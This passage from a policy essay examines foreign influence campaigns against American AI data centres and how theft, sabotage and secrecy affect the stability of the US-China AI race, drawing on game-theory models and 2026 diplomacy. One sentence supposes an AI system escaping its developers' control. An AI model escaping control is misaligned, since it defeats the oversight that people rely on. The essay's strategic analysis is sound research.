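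The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons that criticised American tariffs and accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. The operators told ChatGPT to show only President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments. The operators' vocabulary suggested a connection to China's police, but OpenAI couldn't establish who employed them. The closest thing to an attack on a frontier developer came from related accounts on X, which had claimed since late 2025 that somebody had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI says this was entirely false.

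OpenAI put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now the head of its threat investigations, devised in 2020. The scale has six categories:

1. The posts stay on one platform and within one community.
2. They spread to several communities on one platform, or to several platforms without reaching new communities.
3. They reach several communities on several platforms.
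4. Mainstream media pick them up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat them.
6. They lead to a policy response or to violence.

Category One therefore means that the posts did not spread. Most got little or no visible reaction.

OpenAI can see only the operators who use its products, who may be the careless ones. It has reported elsewhere that Chinese plans for such operations favour Chinese open models, which run on the operators' own computers. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, doubts that a government serious about this subject would use ChatGPT.

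### The 200 accounts on X

In August 2026 X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy. Axios reported the announcement under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which goes well beyond the evidence. X did not say how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

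The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had received no reaction. Some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, so the August announcement mostly covered the same campaign again.

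The campaign was tiny even by the farm's standards, with only one in a thousand of its accounts dealing with the subject. X's announcement got 3.2 million views, which means far more people heard about the campaign than saw it.

### Russian fakes and Bangladeshi pages

*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), by the security company Alethea, makes the broadest case that foreign states are exploiting the issue. It counts roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, or about four a day. Most of this was open propaganda, which falls outside the definition of a covert influence operation, and much of it was accurate. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly every example repeated or translated the work of American journalists and researchers,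 often for readers outside the United States.

Russia spread fabrications about a data centre in Armenia that the American company Firebird is building with Nvidia's chips and the support of the American and Armenian governments. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026), a Russian network put out three fake videos in June and July. The first imitated the news site TechCrunch and warned of an imminent earthquake. The second used the name of a real Gizmodo journalist and predicted power cuts that would ruin investors. The third was made to look as if it came from Iran's armed forces and called the site a military target. That threat was plausible after the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The video got more than 1.6 million views, but 1.4 million came from a single account, and view counts don't show how many people believed it.

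This was the largest known audience for any covert campaign against an AI data centre. But the network had spent months attacking Armenia's pro-Western government before its June election, and had spread false claims about a planned American-backed road and railway. Recorded Future concludes that Russia wanted to stop Armenia's turn towards the West, which would explain all of this even if Russia were not behind in AI.

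Other foreign accounts are probably run just for money. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which regularly attacks data centres, has 44,000 followers and is run from Bangladesh, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). A similar page covers Kansas. Angry posts attract attention, which earns advertising revenue. Industry groups list such accounts as evidence of a Chinese campaign, but admit they can't say how many of the posts China is behind.

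### Claims about Chinese money

Some people accuse China of paying American activists. In May 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a huge data centre in Utah, called local opponents "proxies for the Chinese government". One of the groups he named, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in earlier years, according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. In June O'Leary said he had no evidence that China funded any of the people or groups he had named. Several of them have sued him for defamation.

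The larger sums cited in this debate come from Europe. Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, traces two widely quoted figures to their sources. One is $39 million that Swiss, British and Danish donors gave to 12 American groups opposed to data centres. Most of the money was given over ten years or more, and it was for climate and other progressive causes in general. The average was at most about $325,000 per group per year. The other figure, over $2 billion, covers grants to hundreds of organisations, mostly over similar periods. Senator Tom Cotton cited it in a letter that described a network of foreign actors led by the Chinese Communist Party.

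In December 2025 more than 230 groups signed a letter calling for a national halt to new data centres. Masley found that two of the groups had loose ties to Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American Marxist who lives in Shanghai. Singham's network is the most plausible channel for Chinese influence on American activists. It moved about $278 million into six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023, and its publications follow Beijing's line on major issues. The US government is investigating the network, and Singham has denied taking instructions from any government.

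The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, studied 21 local campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party that shares some leaders with Singham's organisations. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party trained residents to canvass and ran a petition that got 20,000 signatures, and the county paused permits. The campaigners there were Americans acting openly. Masley accepts that the party mattered there, but thinks most of the other campaigns would have ended the same way without it. The institute hasn't shown that Singham funds the party, and it too describes the opposition as mostly homegrown.

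### How opposition grew

Several pollsters have asked the same question more than once. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports four polls by the climate news site Heatmap. Three more series come from Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), Politico's *Poll* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

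| Poll | Opposed at first | Opposed later | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 42% (August 2025) | About 75% (August 2026) | 33 |
| Emerson College | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July 2026) | 21 |
| Politico, within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) | 22 |
| Annenberg | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | 12 |

All four series rise steeply, though their levels differ, partly because the survey questions differ. Annenberg lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose a data centre, and a quarter chose that answer.

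The known Chinese posts are very unlikely to have caused this shift, because some 24 of the 33 points came after the campaign had ended. Heatmap's figure was 51 percent in February, soon after the posts appeared, and about 71 percent in May, long after X had suspended the accounts. A 33-point shift among registered voters also means that more than 50 million people changed their minds, and 90 posts that hardly anybody saw can't explain a change that large.

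Opposition to data centres has clear domestic causes. In 2024, seven states covered by one study approved 130 power-line projects, costing about $4.3 billion, solely to connect data centres. Ordinary customers will pay more than 95 percent of this through their bills. Masley traces worries about water to articles in Bloomberg and the New York Times in May 2025, eight months before the known Chinese posts. He also points out that about 30 percent of proposed solar and wind projects get cancelled, partly because of local opposition, so hostility to large new projects is not limited to AI.

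It is less clear whether people object to the buildings or to the industry. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres jumped while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, and heavy AI users were about as opposed as everyone else. But an experiment in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* suggests that people judge a landfill or a warehouse on its merits but a data centre by their opinion of the AI industry. Both findings could be true if people like using AI but distrust the companies that build it.

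Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, froze data-centre construction in August 2026. He agreed that China was trying to influence the debate, but said his decision came from listening to Texans and had nothing to do with China's efforts.

### The case for taking the threat seriously

Those who worry about foreign influence mostly accept that the opposition is real. Alethea argues that this makes it useful to a foreign state, which can add to existing anger instead of having to create it. AI also makes it cheap to produce posts about a particular town. The company warns that if this continues, permits could stall and projects could go unfinished. That warning is a prediction, since Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure any effect.

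The prediction is plausible. County boards often decide on data centre projects, and a few dozen angry residents at a meeting can sway a board, so a campaign could matter without shifting national opinion. Local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). That probably slowed American AI more than any known foreign attack. A state that added even 1 percent to that total would have delayed another $1.5 billion of construction for the price of some social media accounts. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that many Americans remain unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them, so a campaign could reach many people who haven't made up their minds.

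*China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, recommends sanctions on the contractors and the officials who hire them. Sanctions could make sense even though the campaign failed, since they may discourage a more effective one.

The polls also can't rule out a campaign that nobody has detected. Linvill says China might be secretly paying influencers, though he sees no need for that when so many Americans are already making the argument. An undetected campaign would have had to be far more effective than any known Chinese campaign to explain much of the change.

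### Who gains from a foreign explanation

OpenAI and X, which disclosed the Chinese accounts, both have a large financial interest in data centres. OpenAI needs far more of them, and X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI companies that depend on them. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said in August that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest". Alethea isn't a large technology company, but it sells protection against the kind of threat it describes.

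This is a reason to doubt claims about the campaigns' importance that go beyond the evidence. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the campaigns exist, since Linvill found the posts in his own archive. OpenAI also said that the campaign it reported had failed, which didn't help its case for building more data centres. Masley's scepticism is more credible for a similar reason. He thinks much of the hostility to data centres is misguided, so a Chinese plot would have suited his argument.

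### What did China want?

Somebody in China intended to turn Americans against data centres, and OpenAI has good evidence of this because it could read the instructions. There is much less evidence that the central government has decided to slow American AI in this way. The known operators worked for provincial clients or unidentified employers, and they spent much of their time on dissidents and tariffs. Linvill finds that Chinese state media focus more on praising China's own data centres than on attacking America's.

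OpenAI suggests that such campaigns follow Beijing's economic plans. The five-year plan published in 2021 made advanced rare-earth materials a priority, and fake accounts attacked Lynas the next year. In October 2025 the Communist Party gave AI similar priority in its recommendations for the next plan, and the false claims about ChatGPT followed. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since Chinese plans list many priorities. But OpenAI's explanation fits both cases, while the idea that China runs these campaigns because it is behind fits only the second.

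The United States has used the same methods. In 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had run hundreds of fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against Chinese vaccines. The accounts posed as locals, much as the Chinese ones posed as Texans. American vaccines were generally more effective, but China was supplying the Philippines first, and the military wanted to limit the influence China would gain. As with the neutron bomb, it is hard to say whether the state behind the campaign was ahead or behind.

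## What theft and sabotage do to the stability of the race

Theft can make an AI race more dangerous even if nobody attacks a data centre. It narrows the gap between rivals, and the leader may respond by hurrying, hiding its work or punishing the thief. But keeping thieves out may be dangerous too, because a rival that can't copy has more reason to attack.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state racing to build superintelligence faces a problem whether or not it can keep its secrets. If rivals can steal from the project, they keep pace and the state gains little by racing. If they can't, a rival that believes it is losing may use force.

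Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they point out that anyone who accepts both should expect China to see an American project as a threat to its existence. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

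Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might hide its progress, but a project that large would show up in electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that an attack wasn't worth the risk. That would require a very close race, in which neither country could spare time for safety.

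Theft can make a race that close. A laggard that can copy the leader's work has some hope of keeping up, so it has less reason to attack, but the leader no longer has a lead that would let it proceed more cautiously.

### Does better security raise the risk of war?

If Katzke and Futerman are right, better security lengthens the leader's lead but also raises the risk of conflict. How much it raises that risk depends on whether a state would really go to war over AI.

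Rendall and colleagues argue that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. A government might then risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

This suggests that keeping Chinese spies out of American companies is unlikely to provoke an attack now, because America's current lead doesn't threaten China's survival. It might provoke one later if the same lead came to give the United States military dominance.

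Security is also a matter of degree. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that perfect security is impossible, since spies can bribe, blackmail or persuade employees. A leader with good but imperfect security would keep part of its lead, and its rivals would still learn enough to stay in the race. That may be safer than either extreme, although nobody knows how much leakage would reassure a rival.

Better security also makes some attacks harder, because a network that keeps out spies keeps out saboteurs too. In the earlier example of deterrence by sabotage, a 50 percent chance of domination and a 40 percent chance of a successful strike meant that a laggard should attack if the risk of war was below 20 percent. If better security raised the chance of domination to 70 percent but cut the chance of a successful strike to 10 percent, the laggard should attack only if the risk of war was below 7 percent.

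Katzke and Futerman note that extreme security would probably mean gathering the work in one place, which would make it easier to destroy in a single missile strike. Strict security could therefore make hacking less likely but leave a desperate rival with only more dangerous options. It might also put off some of the best researchers.

### A model of races for risky technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses game theory to work out when a state deploys a technology before it is safe. In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology that brings a decisive advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. After every round, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

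In each round, both states choose whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys also chooses how powerful a version to use, up to its own knowledge level. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge reduces the danger, so a state at level 2 can use a level 1 version fairly safely, at less risk than a state at level 1 would take with the same version.

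The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures enmity, or how much each state would hate to lose to the other. A disaster gives both states −1, so it is always worse than losing.

A simplified version shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Waiting gives it −e, and deploying gives it

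−0.1 − 0.6e

on average. Deploying is better if e is more than 0.25. If the laggard's technology were so poor that it had only a 2 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, deploying would be better only if e were above about 0.83.

The full model gives a similar result. A laggard deploys too early if it strongly fears losing and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of working. The leader may then take more risks, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If such a laggard catches up, the race becomes safer, because both states can get the same performance with less danger. But a laggard that is less hostile, or much less capable, waits while it is behind. If it catches up, it starts to take risks, and the race becomes more dangerous.

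Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and those far behind give up. A runner a little behind the leaders may have a chance only by cutting a corner.

### Who the thief is

The model doesn't include theft, but Stafford and colleagues discuss what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Two very hostile states would take fewer risks with equal knowledge than if one were behind. But weak laggards would become capable, which could greatly raise the risk. A state with a temporary advantage would also be tempted to use it before it disappeared.

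By this reasoning, Chinese copying might make the race safer if enmity between the two countries is high, because China is already a capable laggard. Theft by Iran or North Korea would be more worrying. Neither can build frontier AI, so in the model they would have given up, and stolen AI would bring them back into the race.

The comforting result applies better to a laggard that steals research, including safety research, than to one that steals only model weights. In the theoretical model, a state can't deploy a system more powerful than its own knowledge allows. A state that steals weights can, because it gets the finished system without learning what its makers learned while building and testing it. It may also remove safeguards it doesn't understand.

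Stafford and colleagues also assume that knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the two states do, so their model can't show whether theft discourages the leader from doing research. When several outcomes are possible, they focus on the least dangerous one, but real states may not manage to coordinate on it.

### How copying uses up a lead

A leader can use its lead to be careful, such as by testing a model longer before using it to build the next one. Copying leaves less time for this. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is seven months ahead through its own work and copying cuts that lead by five months. If the leader then stops for three months of safety work while the laggard advances at its normal speed, the leader ends up a month behind.

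| | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before the stop | 7 months | 2 months |
| Lead after a three-month stop | 4 months | 1 month behind |
| Longest stop without falling behind | 7 months | 2 months |

Without copying, the leader can afford the safety work easily. With copying, it has to choose between the work and its lead.

However, a laggard that depends on copying would slow down while the leader stood still, because once it had caught up with the leader's latest model, it would have nothing better to copy. If its own research moved it forward at half its normal speed, it would gain only a month and a half during the stop, and the leader would still be two weeks ahead.

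This example is hard to put real numbers into without a good estimate of how much copying shortens the lead. Mahmood writes that America's lead "might be far larger than seven months" without distillation. If so, seven months is the lead that remains after copying. If copying shortened the lead by five months, the lead without it would be twelve months.

### Does a pause only help thieves?

People who oppose slowing AI development often argue that rivals would use the time to catch up, and theft makes the argument sound stronger. In a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces.

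In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, quotes both remarks and criticises the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win. Abiri argues that if leads disappear within months, it makes no sense to sacrifice lasting safety for them, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. That figure may understate the real gap, but if theft does erode the lead quickly, rushing gains the leader little, and better security would probably protect the lead more than weaker safety rules would.

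The argument against a pause, that China could overtake the United States during one, also fits badly with the popular claim that China can't keep up without copying. If Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is right that a country that distils American models can never get ahead, a pause carries little risk of China overtaking. To do so, China would need either strong research of its own or a large stock of unreleased American work left to steal, and only the second is consistent with the claim that it depends on theft.

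The effect of a pause on a company's lead also depends on what the company pauses. Delaying a model's release while continuing research leaves rivals less to copy and may even lengthen the lead, but a company that stops training loses ground to rivals that do their own research. Spies can still steal weights or methods during either kind of pause.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing on safety grounds, writing that "a healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Theft weakens this plan by shrinking the lead. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan also assumes China would not attack in the meantime and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

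### Secrecy and closer ties with government

Racing tends to make states more secretive, and fear of theft gives them another reason for secrecy. Rendall and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for the United States and China to work together on safety. But they don't yet see the level of secrecy and control that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

Mahmood's brief proposes one form of tighter control. The Pentagon would impose minimum security standards on all American AI developers, not just military contractors. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) would test the companies' defences by simulating sabotage, and intelligence agencies and companies would share information about threats. There is a good case for government help, because a company that loses its model to a foreign state bears only part of the damage. But these ties would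 make a commercial laboratory look more like a military project. Iran justified its attacks on Amazon partly by citing the company's work for the American military, and China might view an AI developer with close links to the NSA in the same way.

Mahmood also calls unvetted foreign researchers a "tremendous insider threat". A ban on hiring them would remove some spies, but American companies would also lose many of their best people, some of whom would probably go to work for Chinese competitors.

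More secrecy doesn't always improve security. According to Mahmood, security staff at AI companies say their employers have discouraged them from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses. The brief recommends legal protection for employees who report such weaknesses.

### Sharing safety research

A leader that worries about theft may also share less of its safety research. Explaining how to control a model can reveal how it works, and a rival may use safety methods to make its own models more useful.

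Stafford and colleagues give another reason for hesitation, unrelated to theft. Making a technology safer can tempt states to use more powerful versions of it. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use the most powerful version they have if each use carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and both choose a cautious version if the laggard catches up. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

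This is less of a problem when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be using their most dangerous versions. In that case, making those versions safer reduces the risk. So if the United States and China are bitter rivals, they may have more reason to share safety research than countries that get along better. Rendall and colleagues also favour joint research, because whoever builds superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. They think joint research might succeed even if other cooperation fails.

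### Copying may calm the laggard and anger the leader

A laggard that can copy has less reason to feel desperate, because it expects to get much of what the leader discovers after a delay of a few months. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would make any advantage from AI short-lived. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to start a preventive war. A leader might therefore benefit from guarding its weights closely but tolerating some distillation, which gives rivals part of its models' abilities but not the models themselves.

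Copying the leader's AI model could make the laggard less desperate and still leave the race less stable, if it made the leader hostile enough. A company that spends billions on a model is likely to resent a competitor that copies it through false accounts, and its government may treat the copying as a hostile act. In Stafford and colleagues' model of the race, enmity never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous.

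### Threats and retaliation in 2026

In July 2026 senior American officials said they would investigate Chinese companies for distillation and might impose sanctions, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry told the newspaper, which the Communist Party controls, that the plans had no basis in fact or law. The ministry called them "typical acts of AI hegemony" and promised to take "all necessary measures".

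The ministry repeated its threat of countermeasures after the September advisory on distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry again accused the United States of double standards. The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be, though new limits on rare-earth exports are an obvious possibility. Xinhua's report of the same statement includes an offer of "constructive and professional discussions" on AI.

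Since then the United States has imposed sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google and restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Neither measure punished distillation, so neither clearly met China's condition for retaliating. Sanctions on DeepSeek or Moonshot for copying American models would test that condition much more directly.

Some Americans want a tougher response. Mahmood writes in a brief that the government "must go on offense", but the brief's five recommendations all concern defense or gathering information. A real offensive, such as hacking Chinese laboratories, would make the United States a saboteur even though it leads the race. China would then have reason to suspect sabotage whenever a training run failed, even if the cause was a faulty chip.

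### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China also began to talk while they were threatening each other. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

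The White House said the United States and China would both call the subject of their dialogue "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but there was no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Later in November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions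 involving AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The announcements of the dialogue and the incident channel mention neither theft nor sabotage. The channel could still help in a crisis. China could use it to quickly deny responsibility if a large American data centre failed, and the United States could use it to warn China about an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. But a denial would help little if the other side assumed it was a lie, and a guilty state would deny sabotage too.

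### Could they agree to hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think that the two countries could agree not to build superintelligence, because racing is so dangerous that each would rather hold back if the other did. They illustrate this with a game in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is better when

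10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true if p is more than one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, no amount of trust would be enough.

The threshold is low because the payoff for racing alone is set at only 2. If a government valued racing alone at 8, it would hold back only if it thought the chance that the other side was holding back was above one in three. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, it would race even if it fully trusted the other side to hold back. Many American politicians talk as if winning the race were worth that much.

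Theft makes racing alone less attractive, since the other country may steal the results, but it also damages trust. American officials who believe that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts to copy Claude are unlikely to take China's word that it has stopped a secret project. Chinese officials who remember the NSA's break-in at Huawei have similar doubts about the United States.

An agreement would therefore need inspections. Katzke and Futerman expect these to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. That seems doubtful in 2026, when the most capable models are commercial products and the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, and both countries would worry that the inspectors were also there to steal.
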